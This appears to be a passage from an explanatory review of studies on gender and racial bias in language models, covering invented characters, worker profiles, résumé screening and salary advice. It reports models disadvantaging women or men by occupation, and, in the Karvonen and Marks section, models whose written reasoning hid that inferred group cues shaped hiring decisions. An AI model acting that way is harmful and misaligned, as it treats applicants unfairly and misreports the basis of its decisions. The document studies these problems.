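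Gadhia and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of something in one condition by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Compared with the base model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after the preference training and 3.14 times as high at the end of training. A ratio of 3.14 would raise the share of women from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%, so it doesn't mean that there were 3.14 times as many women.

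Occupation mattered far more than training. The odds that the worker was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist. The odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist, so the odds for a secretary were more than a thousand times those for a carpenter.

The next table shows how the average can shift towards women while the order of the occupations stays the same. The odds ratios come from the study, but the starting share of 60% for artists is invented.

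| Occupation | Odds ratio against artist | Women before post-training (illustration) | Women after post-training (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 | 92% | 97% |
| Artist | 1 | 60% | 82% |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 26% | 52% |
| Programmer | 0.14 | 17% | 40% |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | 2% | 7% |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | 1% | 3% |

The average share of women across these six occupations rises from 33% to 47%, and engineers change from mostly men to mostly women, but the order of the occupations stays the same. The effect of such a change relative to the real workforce depends on the occupation's starting share. If a model started with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' shares and multiplied the odds that a worker is a woman by 3.14 in every occupation, it would exaggerate the share of women in nursing (87% to 96%), reverse the majority in law (43% to 70%) and reduce the imbalance in carpentry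 (3% to 9%).

The order in the table can't change because the researchers' formula applies a single multiplier to every occupation at each training stage. For the same reason, the odds ratios can't show whether post-training affected some jobs more than others. The shares for individual occupations are better evidence. The researchers found that male-dominated occupations were still the least likely to get a female character after post-training. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would predict, and the gap grew with training.

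The steady rise from stage to stage is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for the three ratios overlap a great deal (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62). All three stages clearly differ from the base model, but the data can't establish that each stage raised the ratio further. The base model can only continue a text, so its prompt ended with the opening words of a story, while the other copies got an instruction. This difference in prompts could explain some of the jump between the base model and the first fine-tuned copy.

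The model's temperature setting had an effect of similar size. A higher temperature makes a language model choose unlikely words more often. By the study's figures, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the odds of a female character by about 60%, so a female character was often the model's most likely choice.

Gadhia and colleagues also had the model write 9,600 stories in which the prompt stated the character's gender. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more than its stories about men. Post-training greatly increased the variety among stories about men, but increased it only a little or not at all among stories about women. Afterwards, the stories about women were less varied than those about men by about half a standard deviation. Although post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman, its stories were more predictable when a user asked for a woman than when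 they asked for a man. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

### More women, in a familiar order

Models other than OLMo also shift towards women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025, a different team from OccuGender's) found the shift in all ten models it tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three sizes of Gemma 2. For each of 106 occupations, each model wrote 75 story openings about a main character with that job and gave the character's full name. A program then inferred the character's gender from the name.

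Women were typically the main characters in 65% to just over 80% of a model's stories. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. The jobs that became mostly female included lawyer and emergency medical worker. The prompt didn't mention gender, so the models weren't simply following a request to be inclusive.

Gemma-2-9B had one of the strongest leans, with a share of men averaging 28 percentage points below the workforce figure. The same model gave 57% of its labels to men in Shan and Mueller's labelling test. The two tests used different lists of occupations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The model seems to lean differently when it labels jobs as Male or Female than when it invents a person. In some hiring experiments, post-trained models also favour women, though choosing a candidate is different from both of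 these tasks.

Evan Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the ranking with two others. One came from the Bureau's figures, and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. The measure was Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of occupations:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

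For every model, the order was closer to people's ratings than to the workforce. Gemma-2-27B had a tau of 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the workforce, which means about 86% and 81% of the pairs, respectively, were in the same order. For GPT-4o, the figures were 78% and 77%. The closer match to the ratings may come partly from the data, because the Bureau combines jobs that the ratings separate. For example, the Bureau reports a single workforce share for writers and authors, so its data don't give an order for the two.

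In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek and Dockum (2023) tested models with ambiguous pronouns. The models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fitted the stereotype for a person's gender. Their choices were closer to people's perceptions than to job statistics, but exaggerated both. This may be because models learn from what people write, and writers describe jobs as they imagine them.

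### GPT-2 and the direction of the question

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 without the post-training that chatbots now get, showed the opposite pattern. When Evan Chen and colleagues gave it the same story prompt, 82% of its main characters were men. They suggest that post-training produced the change. But GPT-2 XL also differs from later models in its size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training as the OLMo study does.

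*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of a smaller GPT-2, seems at first to conflict with the 82%. It collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a" and "The Black man works as a", used them to calculate each group's share of each occupation, and compared the results with US employment data. Most of the shares were close to the real ones. When the model was wrong, it tended to understate the imbalance. In occupations with fewer than 25% women, its share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high on average, and in those with more than 75% it was 6.5 points too low. The shares by ethnicity were also close, especially for Asian and Black workers.

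This method couldn't have detected an overall lean towards men, because Kirk and colleagues entered equal numbers of prompts about men and women, then rescaled the results to the proportions in the real workforce. In the earlier formula, this fixed the shift in advance, so they could measure only the stretch. GPT-2's associations between women and particular jobs could therefore have been fairly accurate even if most of the characters it generated were men.

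The same completions look much more stereotyped when grouped by gender instead of by job. The model's five most common jobs for women made up 41% of its answers for women, while the five most common jobs among real American women cover only 17%. It gave 11% of women the job of nurse, compared with about 4% in reality. Men's jobs were also too concentrated, though less so, with 24% in the top five instead of 10%. GPT-2 could therefore be roughly right that most nurses are women and still be badly wrong about how many women are nurses. Story studies can't detect the second error because they start from an occupation.

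### Other languages and kinds of writing

The lean towards women may also depend on writing in English. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 occupations and 10 domestic tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first asked 695 people in those countries who usually does each job or task. The answers differed by country. For example, Americans said secretaries were usually women, while Indians said they were usually men.

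When the researchers asked the models the same questions, the answers matched the national patterns well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models not adapted to a particular country. They then asked for scripts, podcasts and other media about an American, Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian person doing the same work. On a scale from −2 for always men to +2 for always women, the results were 0.72 points further toward men than the direct answers. In the same five models, the average share of men rose from 44% to 66%, and for the role of cook it rose from 16% to 79%.

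Much of the shift came from requests in local languages. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, English prompts produced only small shifts that could be due to chance. Prompts in Hindi and Yoruba produced shifts four to six times as large, and Swahili roughly doubled the shift, but Hausa had no effect. Grammar doesn't provide a simple explanation, because Hindi and Hausa both have grammatical gender, while Yoruba and Swahili use the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

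Kazemi and colleagues point out that the models' casts resemble those of film and television, where about 75% of characters are men. Asking for a movie script may lead the model to imitate movies. Method could also explain some of the contrast with the English story studies, since Kazemi and colleagues specified a nationality, included domestic tasks and didn't rely on names to identify gender.

"Matching" here means matching what people believe, which may differ from official statistics. In the United States, the survey answers had a correlation of 0.95 with official statistics, although only 30 Americans took part. In India, the correlation was 0.42 overall but 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer. The disagreement was mostly about informal work, where official surveys tend to miss women, so a model that matched the Indian statistics perfectly might be less accurate than one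 that matched public opinion.

Telling the models to include a balanced cast made seven of the eight overrepresent women, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Telling them to match the country's real demographics avoided this but didn't reliably improve the results.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, varied both the language and the kind of text, using 12 models and 18 occupations. Their score was the probability of a character who fitted the stereotype for the job minus the probability of one who defied it. In English, this score was between 0.5 and 0.8 when the models had to pick a gendered word from a list, 0.1 to 0.4 in stories, and about zero in news articles. The English news articles were mostly about women, whatever the occupation, while French stories were mostly about men. In Chinese, all three tasks gave similar scores,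 between 0.2 and 0.7. A finding about English stories may therefore not apply to English news or to French stories.

### The race of invented workers

Far fewer studies look at race. The largest is *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. They requested each profile separately so that the model couldn't balance one against another.

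The models tended to produce the same kind of person repeatedly. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99% of profiles. Unlike the models in Shan and Mueller's labelling test, these three used default settings, which normally allow some randomness, so their probabilities must have strongly favoured one gender. This may be because post-training rewards a model for giving one good answer to a request, but not for producing a representative sample over many requests.

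In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real gender majority, and in 20 of those it made women the majority. In the US, 23% of chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made women 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. In most other combinations, the models exaggerated the real majority.

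Van der Linden and colleagues also fitted curves to separate each model's overall shift towards one gender from its exaggeration of gender differences between occupations. All four models exaggerated the differences. At the median occupation, the estimated shift was 7 to 11 percentage points towards women for three models and 7.6 points towards men for Gemini. These estimates are puzzling because Gemini had the most reversals, and most reversals across the four models favoured women. The shares for individual occupations therefore seem a safer guide than the estimated shifts.

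For race, the average differences from the workforce were large:

| Group | Share in the profiles compared with the workforce |
|---|---|
| White | −31 percentage points |
| Black | −9 points |
| Hispanic | +17 points |
| Asian | +12 points |

The White figure overstates the change because the Bureau's White and Hispanic shares overlap, while the models nearly always gave a person a single label. If both sources counted everyone once, the four differences would add up to about zero, but they add up to −11, so about a third of the apparent loss of White workers probably comes from the way the Bureau counts. The same problem affects the study's claim that the models almost erase people of mixed race. The study treats the overlap, about 33% among cooks, as a measure of mixed-race workers, but much of it must be Hispanic workers whom the Bureau counts twice.

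The fall in Black workers is harder to dismiss. It is smaller in percentage points, but Black people are only about an eighth of the workforce, so a drop of 9 points removes most of them from the generated profiles. In all four models, Black workers almost disappeared from many occupations but remained in a few, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's profiles.

Some of the other results exaggerate a real pattern. About half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, but Gemini made 99.9% of them Hispanic. Others reverse the real majority in ways that no familiar stereotype would predict. The share of librarians who were Asian was 82 percentage points above the real figure in DeepSeek's profiles, and the share of biologists who were Asian was 87 points too high in Mistral's. A model that generates almost the same person every time can differ greatly from the real workforce even without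 a strong stereotype, because a slight preference for one kind of librarian determines nearly every profile.

Unlike the other three models, Gemini generated profiles that were about as racially varied as the real workforce, which the researchers attribute to Google's efforts to increase diversity. This variety didn't make its profiles match the workforce more closely, however. Gemini underrepresented White workers more than the other models did, and it underrepresented Black workers by nearly the same amount as they did.

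Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, asked for 24 stories in one request, so the models could take account of the characters they had already written. The casts were still unbalanced. The researchers asked each model to explain the imbalance, then added its explanation to a new prompt that called for equal representation. This improved the balance by 2% to 20%. The team acknowledges that the explanations may not describe how the models chose the characters, but they can still be useful in a prompt.

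### From the training text to the stories

The order of occupations probably comes from pretraining. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2026) compared the first OLMo model with Dolma, its training dataset of three trillion tokens. According to the 2024 preprint, they searched Dolma for 220 occupations, sampled 100,000 documents for each, and counted the gendered words in the same sentences as the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%. Women were therefore much rarer in the text than in the workforce.

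The team then had three versions of OLMo write about the same occupations, and measured how far each occupation was from an even split between men and women. The average distance in Dolma was 25 percentage points, as if every occupation had a 75-to-25 split. In the base model's writing it was 35 points, or an 85-to-15 split. The base model amplified the imbalance in its training text, mostly by writing even less about women. Changing the prompts or the sampling settings made little difference.

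The cause of the amplification is less clear. Dolma contains all kinds of sentences that mention plumbers, while the prompts asked for text about one plumber at work. The model may have reproduced a part of its training text that was already more male-dominated than the rest, instead of exaggerating the overall pattern. Thaler and colleagues also discarded texts that mentioned both genders, which could affect web pages and model output differently.

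Post-training shifted the imbalance toward women. Women appeared slightly too often in text from the version with only supervised fine-tuning, and they were the majority in most occupations in the fully post-trained version. That version's average distance from an even split was 25 points, the same as in Dolma, but now mostly because there were too many women rather than too few. Even so, construction and repair remained more male than other work, and care work more female. In the later OLMo study, post-training also raised the share of women without removing the differences between jobs.

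The two studies found different results for base models. The first OLMo base model underrepresented women, but the OLMo 3 base model already overrepresented them in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked. If the OLMo 3 result is right, post-training can't be the only source of the shift. The OLMo 3 prompt explicitly asked for gender, which might make the model more likely to pick a woman. The newer model was also trained on more recent text, and the web now contains a lot of writing by chatbots that favour female characters. Neither study tested these explanations.

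To find the cause of the later shift, Gadhia and colleagues examined the 2.1 million examples that OLMo 3's developer used for supervised fine-tuning. Words such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs" appeared about 2.41 million times, and their male counterparts about 2.24 million times. This surplus of 7.7%, or odds of 1.08 that a gendered word is female, seems too small to have multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. When the examples mentioned one of the 15 occupations, they mostly associated it with men, which should have lowered those odds.

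The audit rules out the simplest explanation, that the model copied the overall balance of gendered words, but the pattern could still come from the fine-tuning data. Stories might make up a small part of the examples and feature mostly women, which would barely change the total count. The researchers also classified the gender of each occupation from the users' requests, not from the responses that the model learned to imitate. Counting the main characters by gender in the stories among those responses would be a more direct test.

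The subject of the fine-tuning data may affect which gender a model writes about, though the evidence comes from only two of Kazemi and colleagues' models. UlizaLlama3 is a Swahili model whose developers fine-tuned it largely on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only one of the eight models that wrote about women more often than its direct answers implied, by 0.26 points on the scale from −2 to +2. A Nigerian model with the same base architecture, adapted in a similar way but on different data, shifted towards men by 0.75.

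### Post-training and awareness of race

No comparable study follows the race of invented workers through the stages of training. The nearest evidence concerns word associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training for stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and bad character. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with such a link. Implicit prompts only asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words, such as "revolver" and "wallet".

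Post-training reduced biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised biased answers to implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50% on the implicit prompts. Sun and colleagues propose that the post-trained model no longer considers race when the word "black" is ambiguous, and so doesn't apply what it learned about avoiding racism.

They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answer moved towards colour with the post-trained model's activations, but hardly favoured either meaning with the base model's. They then strengthened the two words' racial meaning in the model by replacing their activations with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race, which reduced the share of biased pairings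 from 97.3% to 71.2%.

A less worrying interpretation of the 91.4% is that the model treats "black" as a colour, in which case pairing it with "revolver" may reflect the colour of guns more than a view of Black people. The experiment on activations fits both this interpretation and the researchers' own, since a model that starts to represent race would drop associations that were only about colour. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, which is below chance.

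The idea could still apply to occupations. A request for a profile of a housekeeper doesn't mention race, so it may not trigger whatever makes a model careful when race is the obvious subject. This would help explain why models that reject racist statements still make almost every housekeeper Hispanic. It can't explain why post-training increased the number of women in stories about engineers, because requests for those stories don't usually mention gender either.

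## Hiring and pay experiments with matched candidates

Associations between jobs and groups matter more when a model screens job applications than when it makes nearly every housekeeper in its profiles Hispanic, because they could deny a qualified applicant an interview. Researchers have found that gender and race affect models' decisions about otherwise identical applicants, usually by a small amount. They disagree about who benefits. Some find a general preference for women, others find a preference for men, and a large study from November 2026 finds that the preference depends on who usually does the job.

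### What the design can identify

In a *matched-candidate experiment*, researchers make versions of an application that differ only in the candidate's name or stated group, and compare the decisions. Economists used this design on employers long before anyone used it on language models, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their résumés. An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so studies of employers compare averages over many applications. A language model can judge exactly the same CV twice, because it normally remembers nothing from one separate conversation to the next. The effect of the cue is then

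effect = average over all CVs of (score with a woman's name − score with a man's name)

Since nothing else has changed, the cue must have caused any difference too large to be chance. Because the design compares candidates with the same profession and education, it is a fairly direct test of causal irrelevance as Fuentes and Mueller define it.

An effect of zero is harder to interpret, since names are weak cues and the model may not have linked the name to a group at all. A nonzero effect doesn't reveal its own cause either. A model might favour women in every job, perhaps because of its post-training, or only in jobs that it associates with women. Only the latter is an occupational stereotype. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing many occupations:

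woman's advantage = general preference + slope × (women's share of the occupation − 50%)

The general preference is the advantage a woman has in an evenly mixed occupation, and the slope is how much that advantage grows as the occupation becomes more female. A model with a general preference for women and no slope is unfair to men in every occupation. If the slope is positive and there is no general preference, the model is unfair to women in carpentry and to men in nursing.

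### Scores for 361,000 résumés

An, Huang, Lin and Tai ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, which they published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 and summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and added names that suggested a Black or White woman or man. Five models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

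All five models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column assumes that an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, which is about 35% of applicants.

| Candidate | Score compared with a White man | Chance of advancing compared with a White man |
|---|---|---|
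| Black woman | +0.379 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White woman | +0.223 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black man | −0.303 points | −1.4 percentage points |

These differences are very small on a 100-point scale. They affect the outcome only for applicants close to the cutoff, but many applicants are. Near a score of 80, an extra tenth of a point raises the chance of advancing by about half a percentage point.

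The table also shows why researchers need to look at gender and race together. Averaged over women and men, Black candidates score only about 0.07 points below White ones, because the advantage of Black women nearly cancels the disadvantage of Black men. A study that compared candidates by race alone could easily miss both effects.

An and colleagues estimate that biases of this size could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the US labour force. These figures describe a hypothetical case in which employers widely adopt such a tool with such a cutoff, not the number of people a model has actually helped or harmed.

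The preference for women held in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, so it looks more like a general preference than an occupational stereotype. It could still be stronger in female-dominated jobs, for example if women had a larger advantage in nursing than in construction.

Two other studies found that models favour women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, varied the race and gender implied by applications for teaching jobs, and found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect this results from developers' attempts to correct bias during post-training, but they haven't tested it. Because most schoolteachers are women, this result alone could reflect either a general preference for women or a stereotype about teaching. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that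 a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé.

### Mr. X or Ms. X

Forcing a model to choose between two candidates can produce much larger differences. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 English-language job adverts from an Indian government website. They showed each advert to six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. The models saw no CVs, so the only information they had was the job advert and the candidates' gender, which "Mr." and "Ms." made obvious.

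Most of the models favoured men, but they differed widely. Ministral chose the woman for 1.4% of jobs, Llama-3.1 for 41.0%, and Gemma-2-9B for 87.3%. Llama-3.1 declined to choose in 6% of cases, and the other models in 1.5% or less.

All this could reflect general preferences, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi removed them. For each model, they adjusted how probable "Ms." had to be before they counted the answer as a vote for the woman, until women got exactly half the interviews. They then measured how differently the women's and men's interviews were spread across occupations, using the *dissimilarity index*:

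index = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of women's interviews in the occupation − share of men's interviews in the occupation|

The index is 0 if women and men get interviews for the same mix of jobs and 100% if they never get interviews in the same occupation. It ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma-2-9B, which means that 38% of the women's interviews in Gemma's results would have to move to other occupations to match the men's distribution. Gemma was also the model that chose women most often. In its stories, it writes mostly about women but still associates particular jobs with women and men.

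The models tended to recommend men for construction work and women for personal care. Mentions of coding, night shifts and frequent travel in an advert also made Llama-3.1 more likely to choose the man, while mentions of writing, empathy and flexible hours made it more likely to choose the woman. About 2% of the adverts stated a preference for one gender, and the models usually complied with it.

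Most models also recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The jobs for which Llama-3.1 chose the woman paid about 9% less than those for which it chose the man, and for Ministral the difference was 57%. Llama-3 was an exception, choosing women for jobs that paid about 16% more. These figures cover only the 36% of adverts that gave a salary range.

These results show which gender a model associates with a job advert when it has to pick one. They are weaker evidence of how it would choose between two real applicants, whose CVs would contain many other details that could affect the choice.

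### The same CVs, in pairs and alone

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had language models write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Each of 22 models then read a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and picked the better candidate. Each model judged the same two CVs again with the names swapped.

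The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and all 22 favoured women. If a model ignores gender and always prefers the same CV, the woman wins one of the pair's two decisions and the man wins the other, so the woman's share is 50%. A share of 56.9% means that the percentage of pairs in which the woman won both times was about 14 points higher than the percentage in which the man did. Something other than gender therefore probably decided the result for most pairs. Most models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so the deciding factor wasn't always the quality of the CV.

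Stating each candidate's gender on the CV increased the preference for women. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and assigned each label equally often to women and men, the preference disappeared, which confirms that the names caused it.

Rozado also had the models score the CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women again scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was negligible. Both tests used the same models and the same CVs, so the format of the question explains most of the contrast. If a model rated a woman's CV 8.01 and a man's 8.00, nobody would notice the difference in separate scores, but the model might still pick the woman every time it had to choose between them.

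The right format depends on how the employer selects applicants. An employer who interviews only the best two has to compare applicants, and small preferences will often break ties. The effect will be smaller if the employer interviews everybody above a certain score, except for applicants near the cutoff.

### Opposite gaps in 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, is the best evidence that occupational associations affect decisions. It tested newer models than the earlier experiments, covered more occupations than most of them, and examined how models write CVs as well as how they judge them. According to Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral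 Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

The models first wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, with each model writing 60 per occupation. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in each prompt and kept the other conditions the same. The models then scored the candidates' suitability and suggested salaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average difference between women's and men's screening scores was close to zero.

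That average combined two opposite patterns. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women are no more than 10% of workers, and higher by about the same amount where women are more than 80% of workers. In terms of the earlier formula, the models had almost no general preference but a clear positive slope.

Suppose men always score 80, while women score 2.7% less in male-dominated occupations (77.8) and 2.7% more in female-dominated ones (82.2). The gaps cancel if researchers include equal numbers of both kinds of occupation, so the average gap depends on which occupations they include.

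| Occupations in the test | Men's average | Women's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 male-dominated | 80 | 77.8 | −2.2 |
| 10 female-dominated | 80 | 82.2 | +2.2 |
| 5 of each | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 8 male-dominated, 2 female-dominated | 80 | 78.7 | −1.3 |

The model is equally biased in every row. A researcher who tested only the mixture in the third row would report no bias, even though the model treats women and men differently in all ten occupations.

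The example gives each occupation equal weight, but real applicants of each gender aren't spread evenly across occupations. If nine in ten applicants for the female-dominated jobs are women and nine in ten for the male-dominated jobs are men, most applicants of both genders benefit from the bias. It harms women who apply to be carpenters and men who apply to be nurses. The share of women or men in an occupation doesn't justify this harm, because it doesn't measure an applicant's skill.

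Shortlisting can magnify a gap as small as 2.7%. In the study's simulation of hiring, women in occupations with less than 10% women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through the first round. That makes women's chance about a tenth lower than men's if half the men get through, and nearly 50% lower if only one man in ten does.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says he thinks the cancelling gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. They probably explain part of it, since two studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions by testing different jobs. But they can't explain why An and colleagues found that women scored higher even in male-dominated jobs. Either the newer models behave differently, or some other difference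 between the two experiments affected the results.

Other studies support the pattern by occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) constructed more than 14,000 CVs representing the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and reported gender. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's for jobs such as truck driving, and men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's for nursing and primary teaching. Rozado also cites a 2024 audit of ChatGPT by Louis Lippens that found gender bias in jobs that were unusual for the candidate's gender.

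### Bias in writing and bias in judging

An applicant may use one model to write a résumé and have another screen it, so gender can affect the result at both stages. The résumés in *Automating inequality?* more often described women than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

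Hiding the name on such a résumé therefore doesn't completely hide the candidate's gender. The 81% applies only to résumés that a model wrote after reading the candidate's gender, so it doesn't measure how well an employer could guess gender from a résumé the candidate wrote.

One can split the total difference between a woman's score and a man's into an effect of wording and an effect of the gender label:

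total gap = (woman's CV labelled "woman" − man's CV labelled "woman") + (man's CV labelled "woman" − man's CV labelled "man")

The first bracket changes only the wording, which the models had chosen, and the second changes only the stated gender. According to Antipov, both changes affected how the models scored the document.

Bias at the writing stage may come partly from missing information. If someone asks for a carpenter's résumé and gives only a gender, the model has to invent the rest and can draw on its associations to do so. When the researchers supplied detailed education and experience, the differences in content shrank. But the bias in judging remained, so a more informative CV didn't fully replace the model's assumptions about gender.

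Instructions didn't work well either. Asking the models to be neutral about gender changed very little. Carrasco Farré reports that telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, over seven times the gap it was supposed to correct. This changes the models' general preference, but the problem is that the preference varies by occupation, so nurses and carpenters would still need different corrections.

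A much smaller experiment found a similar difference between GPT-5's recommendations and its descriptions of people. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked the model to suggest a job, an industry and three adjectives for 24 imaginary Italian graduates, three times each. The jobs and industries didn't differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives did. GPT-5 chose relational and emotional adjectives, such as "empathetic", 27 times for women and 11 times for men, and leadership adjectives, such as "influential", 13 times for women and 25 times for men.

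With 24 profiles, the test could have missed a moderate difference in jobs. The adjective result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.002 suggests. The test for adjectives treats all 216 as independent, but each profile supplied nine and the model may have repeated itself.

### Salary recommendations

The pay differences in *Automating inequality?* don't cancel out in the same way. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations where women's and men's real earnings differ most, the gap reached about $186. Carrasco Farré points out that 1.6% is far smaller than the real pay gap.

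A model predicting what employers pay women on average should reflect the pay gap, but a woman who asks it what salary to request wants to know what her work is worth. If the model suggests a lower figure than it would give a man, she could ask for less without knowing about the difference. Her request would then help preserve the gap that the model had learned.

The result also depended on the gender cue. When the researchers used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them. The cue also mattered in Tonneau and colleagues' salary requests.

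Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports a more dramatic result from researchers at Harvard and MIT, who analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same job candidate got "very different salary advice" depending on gender. Models can advise candidates to negotiate boldly or carefully as well as recommend a salary, so their advice could differ considerably even where the recommended salaries are only 1.6% apart.

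### Realistic job descriptions and an internal correction

Many experiments use short, artificial prompts that make it fairly obvious what the researchers are testing. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined how GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, including Gemma-2 27B, behave when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. In simple prompts, an instruction to avoid discrimination seemed to remove the bias.

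"Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability" found that simple anti-bias prompts stopped working when the hiring task included details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates then differed by up to 12%. Any bias favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones. The models could also infer a candidate's group from subtle cues such as which college they had attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal that this had influenced their decisions.

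A slight preference changes few decisions when a model accepts nearly everyone. Requiring the model to be selective may matter because it then has to choose among good candidates it rates almost equally, much as it does when choosing between two CVs. The company descriptions may have a different effect, perhaps by suggesting what kind of person the employer wants.

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' activations instead. They used a simple set of artificial examples to find the direction in which activations differ between groups, such as women and men. While the model read an application, they replaced the part of its activations along that direction with a fixed, neutral value:

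new activation = old activation − (component along the direction) + (neutral component)

Suppose the component averages 3 for women and 1 for men. The intervention could set it to 2 for everyone, so the model could no longer use it to distinguish women from men. The method resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' treatment of word embeddings, except that they set the gender component to zero. In a language model, zero might be a very unusual value and could disturb the model's other computations.

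The intervention reduced the differences to below 2.5% in all cases and below 1% in most, while largely preserving the models' performance. It also worked in realistic hiring prompts that were very different from the artificial examples. An employer could use the intervention only if it can change the model's activations, which excludes commercial models offered only through an online service.

The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance whom the model favours, and this is a major advantage over telling a model to favour women. It can reduce a general preference and an occupational stereotype at the same time, because both depend on the model's representation of the candidate's group. But Karvonen and Marks found biases that consistently favoured women, so their results don't show how well it would correct the opposite gaps in *Automating inequality?*

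### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that their headline results are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Task | Overall result for gender |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score one résumé | Small preference for women |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose Mr. or Ms. for a job advert | Most models prefer men, but one strongly prefers women |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Women win 56.9% of choices |
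| Rozado | Score one CV | Negligible preference for women |
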